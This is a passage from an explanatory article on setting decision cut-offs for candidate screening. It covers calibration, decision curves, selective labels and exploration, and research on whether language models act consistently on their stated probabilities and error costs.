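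The Brier score's equal weights are a drawback for the firm. Predicting 60% for applicants with an 80% chance adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score but costs the firm nothing. Predicting 1% for applicants with a 6% chance adds only 0.0025 but costs $200 per applicant. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging over a plausible range of cut-offs. For the employer who was unsure what a missed candidate costs, that range would be 2.5% to 10%.

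Decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, show each cut-off separately. At a cut-off of t, they plot the

net benefit = (suitable people invited / all applicants) − (unsuitable people invited / all applicants) × t / (1 − t).

The useful model described earlier invites 94 suitable and 306 unsuitable applicants out of 1,000. At a 5% threshold, its net benefit is 0.094 − 0.306/19, or about 0.078, compared with about 0.053 for inviting everyone. Multiplying the difference by 1,000 applicants and $19,000 gives $480,000, the same saving as before.

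Decision curves are useful when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one with an AUC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, the other with an AUC of 0.61. A doctor can't tell from these facts which model to use, but a decision curve compares the models at the cut-off where the doctor would act.

A software vendor has a harder problem, because it sells one model to many employers, and the same error can cause each of them a different loss. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for this case, decision calibration. It requires that each customer in a stated class can correctly calculate its average loss from the predictions alone, and that none would do better by using a decision rule designed for another customer's losses.

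For two outcomes, ordinary calibration already provides this guarantee. Decision calibration matters when a model predicts more outcomes, such as whether a new employee will leave early, struggle, do well or excel. The data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, but decision calibration needs far less if each customer has only a few actions to choose from. Zhao and colleagues tested it on images of seven kinds of skin lesion. A hospital that trusted the original model would usually have lost much more than it expected, but after they corrected the model, the actual and expected losses almost matched. The guarantee covers averages over many patients, not any one patient. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also shows that decision calibration is computationally hard to achieve with many outcomes, even for customers with only two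 actions.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines two measures of how much a decision maker could lose by trusting a miscalibrated model. The fixed decision loss is the amount lost in one particular decision problem. It is $60,000 in the earlier example, where eight of the 100 applicants labelled 4% were suitable. The calibration decision loss is the largest such amount over all problems whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If it is low, no customer with payoffs in that range would lose much by trusting the model.

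Nobody can reliably estimate the worst case from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues explain that if every applicant gets a slightly different probability, someone looking back can match each number to its outcome, so even a perfect model appears to cause large losses. They have customers round the probabilities before acting on them, and prove that their new measure then limits every customer's loss and can be estimated from a sample of moderate size. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) instead compares the model only with a limited family of corrections. An employer with one cost matrix needs neither method, since it can count the suitable applicants on each side of its own cut-off.

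### What the model predicts

All these checks compare predictions with a recorded outcome, which in hiring is rarely suitability itself. A vendor may train its model to predict whom recruiters hired in the past, how managers rated those hires, or how well they later performed. A model can be perfectly calibrated for one of these outcomes and badly wrong about the others.

Past hiring decisions are the easiest outcome to obtain for training a model, but the least relevant. If a firm hires 20 of every 1,000 applicants, although 100 are suitable, an accurate probability of being hired averages 2%. The 5% cut-off is meant for the probability of being suitable, because the $19,000 is the firm's cost of missing a suitable person. Applying it to the probability of being hired would exclude many suitable people. A model trained on past hiring also reproduces the recruiters' habits. Babii and colleagues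 mention an experimental CV-screening tool at Amazon that marked applicants down for terms associated with women.

Manager ratings are closer to what the firm wants to know, but they depend on the manager as well as the employee. Measured performance, such as sales, is better where it exists, though it takes months or years to collect and leaves out much of what makes a good colleague. Both are available only for people the firm hired. Courts face a similar problem. The Broward County data show whether a defendant was arrested again, which isn't the same as committing another crime.

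Sometimes the firm can convert the probability of one outcome into the probability of another. Suppose its model predicts who will pass the interview, and interviewers pass 90% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. An applicant with a 5% chance of being suitable then has a 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14% chance of passing, so a firm whose cut-off for suitability is 5% should set its cut-off for the model's score at 14%.

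This works only if interviewers make mistakes at the same rate for everyone. If they pass 90% of suitable men but only 60% of suitable women, a woman needs an 8% chance of being suitable to have a 14% chance of passing, while a man needs only 5%. Recalibrating the model against more interview results would not reveal the problem, because its predictions of who passes are already correct. The firm would need a measure of suitability that doesn't come from the interviewers to find it.

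## What if the outcomes of rejected applicants are never seen?

An employer usually finds out whether an applicant was suitable if it interviews them, but almost never if it turns them down, because they go elsewhere. Its records therefore include wasted interviews but not missed candidates, although a missed candidate costs 19 times as much in the running example.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a label is a recorded outcome. Banks have the same problem, since they see whether someone repays only if they make the loan. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D’Amour recalls advising a company on automating small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there were no such records when the model would have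 granted a loan that an officer had refused.

### How the cut-off drifts upwards

Suppose the firm's model is perfectly calibrated and sorts 1,000 applicants into four groups. There are 100 applicants with a 40% chance of being suitable, 200 with 15%, 300 with 8% and 400 with 1.5%. The table compares three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Interviews | Suitable people found | Recorded cost (wasted interviews) | Unrecorded cost (missed candidates) | True total |
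|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 94 | $506,000 | $114,000 | $620,000 |
| 10% | 300 | 70 | $230,000 | $570,000 | $800,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | $60,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,200,000 |

A manager reviewing the first year sees that 276 of the 300 interviews in the 8% group were wasted, and raises the cut-off to 10%. The next year's figures look better, so the manager raises it again. The share of interviews that find someone suitable has risen from 16% to 40%, and the recorded cost has fallen by 88%, but the true cost has almost doubled. If the firm searched these records for the cut-off with the lowest recorded cost, as scikit-learn's example does with loans, it would end up interviewing no one, because holding no interviews has a recorded cost of zero.

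A firm that keeps its cut-off at 5% can still become too strict if its estimated probabilities become too low. Suppose recruiters interviewed a random 150 of the 300 applicants in the 8% group and found 12 suitable people. If the developer of the next model counts the other 150 as unsuitable, the group's rate becomes 12 in 300, or 4%, and the firm stops inviting applicants from that group. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, say this way of filling in missing outcomes is common.

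Bad luck can have the same effect. If the firm interviews 20 people from a group in which each applicant has an 8% chance of being suitable, there is a 19% chance that it finds no suitable applicants. If it then gives up on the group, it sees no further outcomes that could correct its mistake. If it had been too optimistic about the group instead, it would have kept interviewing and discovered that its estimate was too high.

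### Checking the model against past outcomes

The firm can't use its own data to check the model's calibration below the cut-off, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Suppose the model gives each of 400 applicants a 2% chance of being suitable when their true chance is 8%. The firm rejects them all, which costs it $240,000 more than interviewing them would have, but its records look the same as they would if the model had been right.

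Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the accepted cases that most resemble the rejected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such corrections usually assume that every case had some chance of acceptance. That assumption is rarely reasonable, because the people experts find easiest to reject never appear in the data.

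The firm does have outcomes above the cut-off, but they may come from unrepresentative applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have identical entries in the firm's database, and 20 of them also sent an impressive cover letter, which the database doesn't store. Six of those 20 are suitable, compared with two of the other 80. A recruiter who reads the letters interviews only the 20, so the recorded success rate is 30%. A model trained on the database then gives all 100 applicants a 30% chance of being suitable, although only 8% of them are. If the firm replaces the recruiter with the model, it interviews the other 80 as well, which adds $40,000 to its expected loss.

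### Interviewing some low scorers at random

The most direct remedy is to interview a random sample of the applicants below the cut-off. The sample has to be random because recruiters who pick the low scorers they find promising will again be using reasons that the database doesn't record.

By the earlier formula, interviewing an applicant with a 2% chance of being suitable adds $600 to the firm's expected loss, and no interview can add more than $1,000. Exploring is much more expensive at the offer stage. With the earlier figures for a finalist and a reserve candidate, the cut-off is 80%, and hiring a finalist with a 60% chance of being suitable adds $8,000 to the expected loss.

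Suppose 400 applicants a year get a score of 2%, and the firm believes there is a 90% chance that this score is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 8%. Each applicant then has a 2.6% chance of being suitable, so the expected cost is $480 for one exploratory interview and $48,000 for a hundred.

If the hundred interviews find at least six suitable people, 8% becomes the more probable figure and the firm should start inviting the whole group. The chance of this is 82% if the true figure is 8%, and less than 2% if it is 2%. Inviting the group saves $240,000 a year if the true figure is 8% and loses the same amount if it is 2%. Weighted by their probabilities, these savings and losses mean that the experiment reduces the expected loss by about $16,300 in each later year, or $163 per exploratory interview. It pays for itself after three years, so it suits a firm that recruits for the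 same job every year but not one that is filling a single post.

The one-shot rule would reject all 400 applicants, because it counts only the losses from the present decision. Let V be the amount by which an interview reduces the expected loss on later applicants. Interviewing an applicant with a chance p of being suitable then has the lower total when

p ≥ 0.05 − V / $20,000.

If V is $480, the cut-off falls to 2.6%. The firm is still minimising expected loss, but over all its future applicants instead of one at a time. (A further test of the same applicant is different, because its result helps with that applicant's own decision.)

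Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds the best policy for a simplified case where all applicants look alike and share an unknown chance of success. If later results count for somewhat less than present ones, the best cut-off starts below the one that would be best for a single decision and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. The decision-maker may eventually stop accepting anyone, and could be wrong to stop. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always gives applicants some chance of acceptance, however bad the results have been.

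### Comparing lenient and strict recruiters

A firm can also learn from differences between its recruiters, if it assigns applicants to them at random. Suppose two recruiters each get 1,000 applicants. The strict one invites 100, of whom 25 are suitable, and the lenient one invites 300, of whom 49 are suitable. The lenient recruiter interviewed 200 more people and found 24 more who were suitable, or 12%. That is well above the 5% cut-off, so the strict recruiter is turning away people the firm should interview. This assumes that the lenient recruiter would have invited everyone the strict one did.

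*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to test a model, with a method it calls contraction. The firm takes the lenient recruiter's 300 interviewees, whose outcomes it knows, and keeps the 100 with the highest model scores. If 33 of them are suitable, the model has done better than the strict recruiter with the same number of interviews, and the firm didn't have to guess anyone's outcome. Contraction works even when recruiters use information that the model lacks. But it can't test a model that would invite more people than the most lenient recruiter does, which is the test a firm needs if all its recruiters are too strict.

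The best-known study of this kind is about bail. American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial or release them, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) deals with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, following an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

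Both results would require releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the results depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved. Judges may also want to prevent violence in particular or reduce racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that violent crime also fell in their simulations, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. In a later analysis of New York City judges, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

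### Trials and bounds

A firm that wants to know whether a model helps its recruiters can run a randomised trial. Suppose recruiters working alone handle 1,000 applicants and interview 200, of whom 50 are suitable. Recruiters who see the model's scores handle another 1,000 and interview 250, of whom 56 are suitable. Since the firm assigned applicants at random, both sets of applicants should contain about the same number of suitable people. The recruiters with the model therefore missed about six fewer suitable people, which saves $114,000, and wasted 44 more interviews, which costs $44,000. The model saves the firm about $70,000, and the firm can calculate this without knowing how many suitable people either group of recruiters missed.

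D'Amour explains the general version of this result, which Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues proved in 2025. The result requires that an applicant's outcome depend only on whether the firm accepts them, not on how it reached that decision. Interviewers who go easier on people the model recommended would break this condition. The result also requires that one applicant's outcome not depend on decisions about the others.

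The trial can't give an exact figure for a model that decides without a recruiter, because the model might invite people whom every recruiter turned down. It can only give bounds, meaning the best and worst results that fit the data. Suppose the model would invite 50 people whom the recruiters rejected. Each would gain the firm $19,000 if suitable and cost it $1,000 if not, so the best and worst results differ by 50 × $20,000, or $1 million. Combining outcomes from both halves of the trial narrows the range, but it may still be too wide to show whether the model should decide alone.

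The firm can narrow the range further by making assumptions about the people it rejected. Suppose 24% of interviewees with a certain kind of CV were suitable. If the firm assumes that rejected applicants with the same kind of CV are at least a quarter as likely to be suitable, but no more likely, their chance is between 6% and 24%. That whole range is above the cut-off, so the firm should interview them. If it lowers the minimum from a quarter to an eighth, the range is 3% to 24%, which includes the cut-off.

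*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind and finds, in data from an Australian bank, that the choice of assumption substantially changes the predicted credit risks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gets only bounds when decision-makers saw information that the algorithm lacks. To get exact estimates, it assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded information, and that people in every such group had a real chance of being either selected or rejected. A firm can make both assumptions true by choosing some of its interviewees by lottery, which is a strong reason to pay the $480.

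### An algorithm that explores

Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications to a large American company from 2016 to 2019 to test whether a CV-screening algorithm should explore. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

The researchers built two models from the 2016 and 2017 records and used them to choose which applicants from 2018 and 2019 to interview, inviting as many people as the recruiters had. One model only exploited past data, picking the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added an exploration bonus to that estimate, and the bonus was larger for applicants with characteristics that were rare in the data. An applicant with a 9% estimate and a 10-point bonus would rank above one with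 a 12% estimate and a 4-point bonus. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated both models with new outcomes.

| | Recruiters | Model that only exploits | Model that explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired (estimates for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women among interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models appear far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, and the exploring model also selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants. Even when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from that model, 14% of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic.

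The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the models selected. The researchers inferred the missing outcomes from interviewees with similar records, which works only if recruiters had no important information that the records lacked. That is more plausible here than in most firms, because the recruiters never met the applicants and generally didn't see cover letters, since the company's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields.

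Because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, the researchers could compare strict screeners with lenient ones. If screeners had been good at spotting hidden strengths, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees, but they didn't. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient screener. The company hired 8.5% of those the exploring model scored in the top half and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. This gap is much smaller than the one between 27% and 10%, and given the reported standard errors, it could easily be due to chance. The models probably do choose better than the recruiters, but the table may exaggerate their advantage.

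Even 6.3% is slightly above the example firm's cut-off, so a firm with those costs should interview low-scoring borderline applicants too, if being hired means being suitable. But hiring is an imperfect measure of suitability, because an offer depends on the interviewers' judgement and an applicant can decline it. The researchers had job performance data for only a few hundred of the people hired, too few to establish whether using the models also leads to better hires.

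The study gives less support to the claim that exploring pays off over time. Neither model showed signs of learning during the 16 months, and the one that only exploited had a slightly higher estimated hiring rate. The evidence for learning comes from simulations. In one, the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model was already inviting more Black applicants, so it detected the change much sooner, though the other model eventually caught up. When the researchers made a group weaker instead, the exploring model sharply reduced its invitations to that group.

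The exploring model had little chance to learn from the real data, because the researchers could update it only with outcomes for people the recruiters had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, the researchers could use only those five outcomes. Li and colleagues write that the ideal test would be an experiment that randomised the screening method.

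## Can a language model supply the probability or make the decision itself?

The models discussed so far learn from an employer's records of past applicants. A language model learns from general text and can assess a CV without those records. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen applicants with general-purpose models that nobody has adapted to the task.

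The firm in the example could use a language model in three ways. It could ask the model for the probability that an applicant is suitable, and use ordinary code to invite everyone at 5% or above. It could tell the model what a wasted interview and a missed candidate cost, and ask whether to invite the applicant. Or it could ask whether to invite the applicant without mentioning costs, which is simplest but leaves the cut-off to the model.

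### Deciding without stated costs

Even when a model is given no error costs, its decisions imply some. Comparing those decisions with the model's probabilities shows roughly what the implied costs are, as with any other cut-off.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for medical diagnosis. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each patient, they asked the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then searched for the costs that best explained the decisions, allowing for some randomness.

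The best-fitting costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models stated when asked accounted for only 24% to 58%, and usually exaggerated the weight the models gave to a missed disease. A firm therefore can't learn a model's cut-off by asking for it.

The implied costs also changed with the prompt. In some tasks the models deferred almost every patient, as if deferring had almost no cost. When the prompt included a probability, even one the same model had given earlier, the models made many more diagnoses. A recruiter who adds a line to a prompt could shift the cut-off in the same way without noticing. In the four-group example in the last section, moving the cut-off from 5% to 20% almost doubled the firm's true cost.

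### Small models that know the costs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the prompt does state the costs. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, all with between about 2 and 12 billion parameters. These are small models, but an organisation can run them on its own computers, which matters if applicants' data must stay on site.

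The researchers turned ten records from each of 20 public datasets into short descriptions. The datasets cover subjects such as loans, illness, education and equipment failure. In one example, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the question is whether the student will drop out. The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times, without mentioning actions or costs, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked for both a probability and a decision. If unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever it puts the probability of dropping out at one in eleven (about 9%) or higher.

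The experiment used five pairs of costs, which put the cut-off between 9% and 91%, and eight wordings of the problem. The wordings described an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, a trade, or a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one, or gave only the ratio of the costs. None stated the cut-off. With two repetitions, each model made 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt.

When the prompt asked for a short answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had stated. For example, a model might give the student a 30% chance of dropping out and then withhold support. That is a mistake whether or not 30% is accurate. The larger models did barely better than the smaller ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen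 models, but the rate was still at least 15% for the other three.

The probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned payoffs. With short answers, the typical shift was between 16 and 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation between answers. These shifts are errors too, because how harmful it would be to miss a candidate doesn't affect whether the candidate is suitable. With a 5% cut-off, a 16-point shift would be enough to turn a clear rejection into a clear invitation.

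In a further test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the problems and added an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. For these problems, the model was supposed to give a probability, name the missing cost or costs and make no decision. With short answers, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of all problems. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%, so the models must also have made many mistakes on the complete problems. An employer who forgets to state the cost of a wasted interview shouldn't count on a small model to point out the omission.

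### What fine-tuning fixed

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that paired the probability the model originally gave with the action that has the lowest expected loss at that probability. Some models learned from short answers and others from worked calculations. The researchers left out five of the 20 subjects and, in each round, two of the eight wordings, so that they could test whether the models had learned the rule or only the examples.

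Training on short answers reduced contradictions for every model, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and the sixth did better on new subjects. The models had more trouble with new wordings, and when training left out a whole type of wording, such as both the bet and the trade, they still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions.

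With worked calculations, the three models that were already good at step-by-step reasoning got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong on familiar wordings. But on unfamiliar types of wording, three of the six models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason step by step. This matters more to a software vendor whose customers write their own prompts than to an employer that uses one fixed prompt.

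Training on short answers also made the models much better at noticing missing costs. The smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others at least 93%. But models trained to check for missing costs still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete problems. Another system used one fine-tuned model to check for missing costs and a second, trained on worked calculations, to solve the complete problems. It handled 88% to 99% of problems correctly and was the most accurate system for five of the six models. An employer could replace much of the first model's checking with a form that can't be submitted until someone has filled in both costs.

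Fine-tuning can also have side effects. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times and found that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often gave contradictory answers, on subjects including AI safety, while frontier models, the most capable available, rarely did. The fine-tuned models were built for research into unusual behaviour, so they may be less consistent than a model trained to apply error costs, but an employer should still test a fine-tuned model on every task it will be used for.

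### Do stronger models do better?

Early results were discouraging. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that the probabilities models gave often broke the rules of probability theory, in ways that resemble human errors. Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and found that a model can report well-calibrated probabilities and still not act consistently on them.

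Tests of newer models are more encouraging, and one of them used the same cost ratio as the running example. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case, they asked three questions about how probable the event was and 13 that called for a decision.

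Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three, and the three decisions in each set always had the same right answer. One set had a cut-off of 5%. It consisted of a rule to act if the probability was above 5%, a choice in which a missed case was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that won 19 points if the event happened and lost one point otherwise. The other sets had cut-offs of 10%, 20% and 33%.

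Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case, standing for the model's belief, could predict the model's answers. They measured this with an index that works like the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The index was between about 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. A high score means that a model's answers rise and fall together, but its cut-offs could still be in the wrong place, so they estimated the cut-offs separately. Weaker models' cut-offs depended on the wording, and the probability at which these models acted was often higher when acting was described as a bet. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cut-offs they plotted, the wording made little difference and the cut-offs were the closest to those in the instructions.

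GPT-5, an older model, was less reliable in the revealed-preference study. When Yamin and colleagues stated the costs, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings at high reasoning effort and a quarter at minimal effort. Suppose a model starts with a cut-off of 20%, and the firm tells it that a missed candidate costs 19 times as much as a wasted interview. The cut-off should fall to 5%, but if the model's decisions shift only enough to imply a ratio of 9 to 1, it falls to 10%. Each applicant the model then rejects at 8% adds $600 to the firm's expected loss.

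The results of the two studies may differ because GPT-5.6 Terra is more capable than GPT-5. They may also differ because only the GPT-5 study included an option to defer, which made the problem harder by requiring the model to weigh three costs instead of two.

Reasoning before answering also makes a large difference. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 the costs and a probability it had reported earlier, and asked it only to choose an action. It chose the action with the lower expected loss every time with medium reasoning effort, but only about 88% of the time without reasoning. An employer that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore get about one decision in eight wrong, while a spreadsheet would do the same calculation without error.

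### What the stated probability leaves out

A firm could ask a language model for a probability and leave the decision to code without losing anything if that probability reflected all the information the model used about an applicant. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' stated probabilities are this complete. If they are, then among patients given the same probability of illness, the model's decisions should not help predict who is actually ill. If the decisions do help, the model must have used information that its stated probability did not include.

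For example, suppose a model gives each of 200 job applicants a 4% chance of being suitable, and eight of them are. The estimate is accurate on average, but code with a 5% cut-off rejects them all, and missing the eight suitable applicants costs $152,000. Suppose the same model, when asked for decisions, would invite 50 of the applicants, of whom five are suitable. That would waste 45 interviews, at a cost of $45,000, and miss three suitable applicants, at a cost of $57,000, for a total of $102,000.

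The researchers tested the same four models on the same four medical problems as in the revealed-preference study. In all 16 combinations, the model's decisions contained some information about the patient that its stated probabilities did not. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove this discrepancy, though it was usually small in the stronger models. Using the decision along with the probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

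Smolin and Wilder also found that a single probability stated by a strong model summarizes its other answers well. For the best models, that probability predicted the answers to other questions more than 90% as well as all the model's remaining answers combined.

A single answer can still be far from the average, because the model's reasoning varies from one run to the next. In an experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Suppose a model gives one applicant 2%, 3%, 4%, 9% and 12% on five runs. If the firm trusts the average of 6%, it should invite the applicant, but it would have rejected the applicant based on any one of the first three runs. Five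 runs of a language model cost very little compared with a $1,000 interview.

### Coherence is not accuracy

A model can be coherent, in that its decisions follow from its probabilities and the costs, and still be useless to the firm. For example, if 10% of applicants are suitable but the model gives each one a 1% chance of being suitable and therefore rejects them all, the firm misses every suitable applicant. The fine-tuning described above can't prevent this, because it trained the models to keep their original probabilities, however inaccurate those were.

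Sun and colleagues measured both faults by inventing problems with known correct probabilities. In each problem, the model sees a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. It gives a probability and, in separate conversations, makes decisions at nine cut-offs from 10% to 90%. The researchers compare the expected loss from its decisions with the lowest achievable loss, and divide the excess into two parts:

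excess loss = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability.

The first part is the loss from applying the costs correctly to the model's stated probability. The second part is the remainder, which can be negative if the model's own decisions are better than those based on its stated probabilities.

With no features or one, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes when they reasoned first. With five features they made some, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 at medium effort had an excess loss of 0.021, where 1 is the cost of the costlier mistake. Wrong probabilities accounted for 0.017 of that, so following the costs more faithfully would have helped little.

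The tables may exaggerate these errors. The correct probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so, and a model could reasonably have looked up past cases with the same features as the new one. Scoring the answers against the frequencies in those matching cases reduced the average excess loss by 25% for problems with five features.

Sun and colleagues also found that training a model to improve its probabilities may do little to improve its decisions, and vice versa. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on weather forecasts. Rewarding it for accurate probabilities reduced the loss from wrong probabilities by 0.125, but its total loss fell by only 0.024 when they asked for its decisions separately. Rewarding it for good decisions reduced its total loss by 0.184, but its stated probabilities hardly improved. An employer that also wants the probability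 should therefore check it separately, even if the model's decisions are good.

### Screening CVs

All the evidence so far comes from patients, games and invented tables, so it doesn't establish how well language models can judge job applicants. This is hard to test, mainly because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. Castleman and colleagues got around this by using CVs whose ranking is known. They started from 186 real job advertisements in 25 categories and, for each one, had language models write a CV that exactly met the requirements. They then made a weaker version by removing some required qualifications and a stronger one by adding some that the employer had listed as desirable.

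The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Larger and newer models generally did better, but many scored below 95%, and models made more mistakes when the two CVs were similar. Claude Sonnet 4 had written some of the CVs, and models may favour their own writing, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write CVs as well.

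The 96% score came from easy pairs, in which one candidate had every qualification the other had, and more. Among real applicants, one might have more experience and the other a better degree. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient. The test also measures only how well a model ranks candidates, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in details such as a name associated with a race or gender. The models could decline to choose, which was the right answer, but they didn't do so reliably. In some occupations they chose one group more often. For example, some models favoured Black and female candidates for software engineering jobs.

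*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested whether decisions change when a CV presents the same skills differently. Of the language models, Llama-3.1-8B recovered the known order of candidates best, with a score of 0.781, and Mistral-7B scored 0.644. But better ranking didn't make a model more stable. Decisions changed in only about 4% and 5% of cases with two simple keyword-matching methods, which ranked candidates worse than both language models. An applicant close to the 5% cut-off could therefore be accepted or rejected because of the CV's layout.

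These two models are small and old, and employers can now use stronger ones than any that Castleman and colleagues tested. The trend in both ranking and coherence suggests that the newest models would do better. Neither study compared a model's probabilities with how real applicants turned out, and the firm needs that comparison before it applies a cut-off. It could make the comparison using its own past interviewees and a random sample of low scorers whom it also interviews.

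### Putting the decision rule outside the model

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that software built around language models should make its decisions in a separate layer. This layer keeps a probability for whatever the decision depends on, updates it as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The language model only supplies evidence. They think making the model itself reason this way would be computationally demanding, difficult and unnecessary. For the firm, the separate layer could be a few lines of code that hold the two costs and the base rate.

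The experiments by Sun and colleagues allow a direct test of this proposal, because their "loss from a wrong probability" is the loss if code makes the decision. For problems with five features, the excess losses were:

| Model | The model decides | Code applies the costs to its stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 0.057 | 0.014 |
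| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 |

Using code to make the decision from the model's stated probability works much better for models that answer without reasoning, and the fine-tuning study's results for small models suggest the same. For models that reason first, the difference is small, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made better decisions itself than code would have made from its stated probabilities. The comparison slightly favours code because the stated probabilities were averages of five answers. It also doesn't include cut-offs below 10%.

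At least for the strongest models, there are therefore reasons besides accuracy to use code. With code, the employer can see the cut-off, change it when the costs change, and explain a decision afterwards. Code also keeps the costs fixed when the prompt is reworded, although the probability may still change.

Papamarkou and colleagues consider the objection that prompting a capable model already works well. They accept this for tasks where little is at stake and people can easily correct failures. Screening a CV is a simple task, but a wrong rejection is hard to correct because the employer never learns that it was wrong.

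A more serious problem is that the model's decisions can contain information that its stated probability omits. Papamarkou and colleagues' own method addresses this by treating everything the model returns as evidence and using past outcomes to learn how much weight to give it. In the example of 200 applicants at 4%, the firm could record both the probability and the model's recommendation. With enough past outcomes, it would learn that among applicants rated 4%, those the model recommends inviting have a 10% chance of being suitable, while the others have a 2% chance. The code could then invite the first group and reject the second. Learning from past outcomes also corrects stated probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, as the recalibration methods described earlier do.

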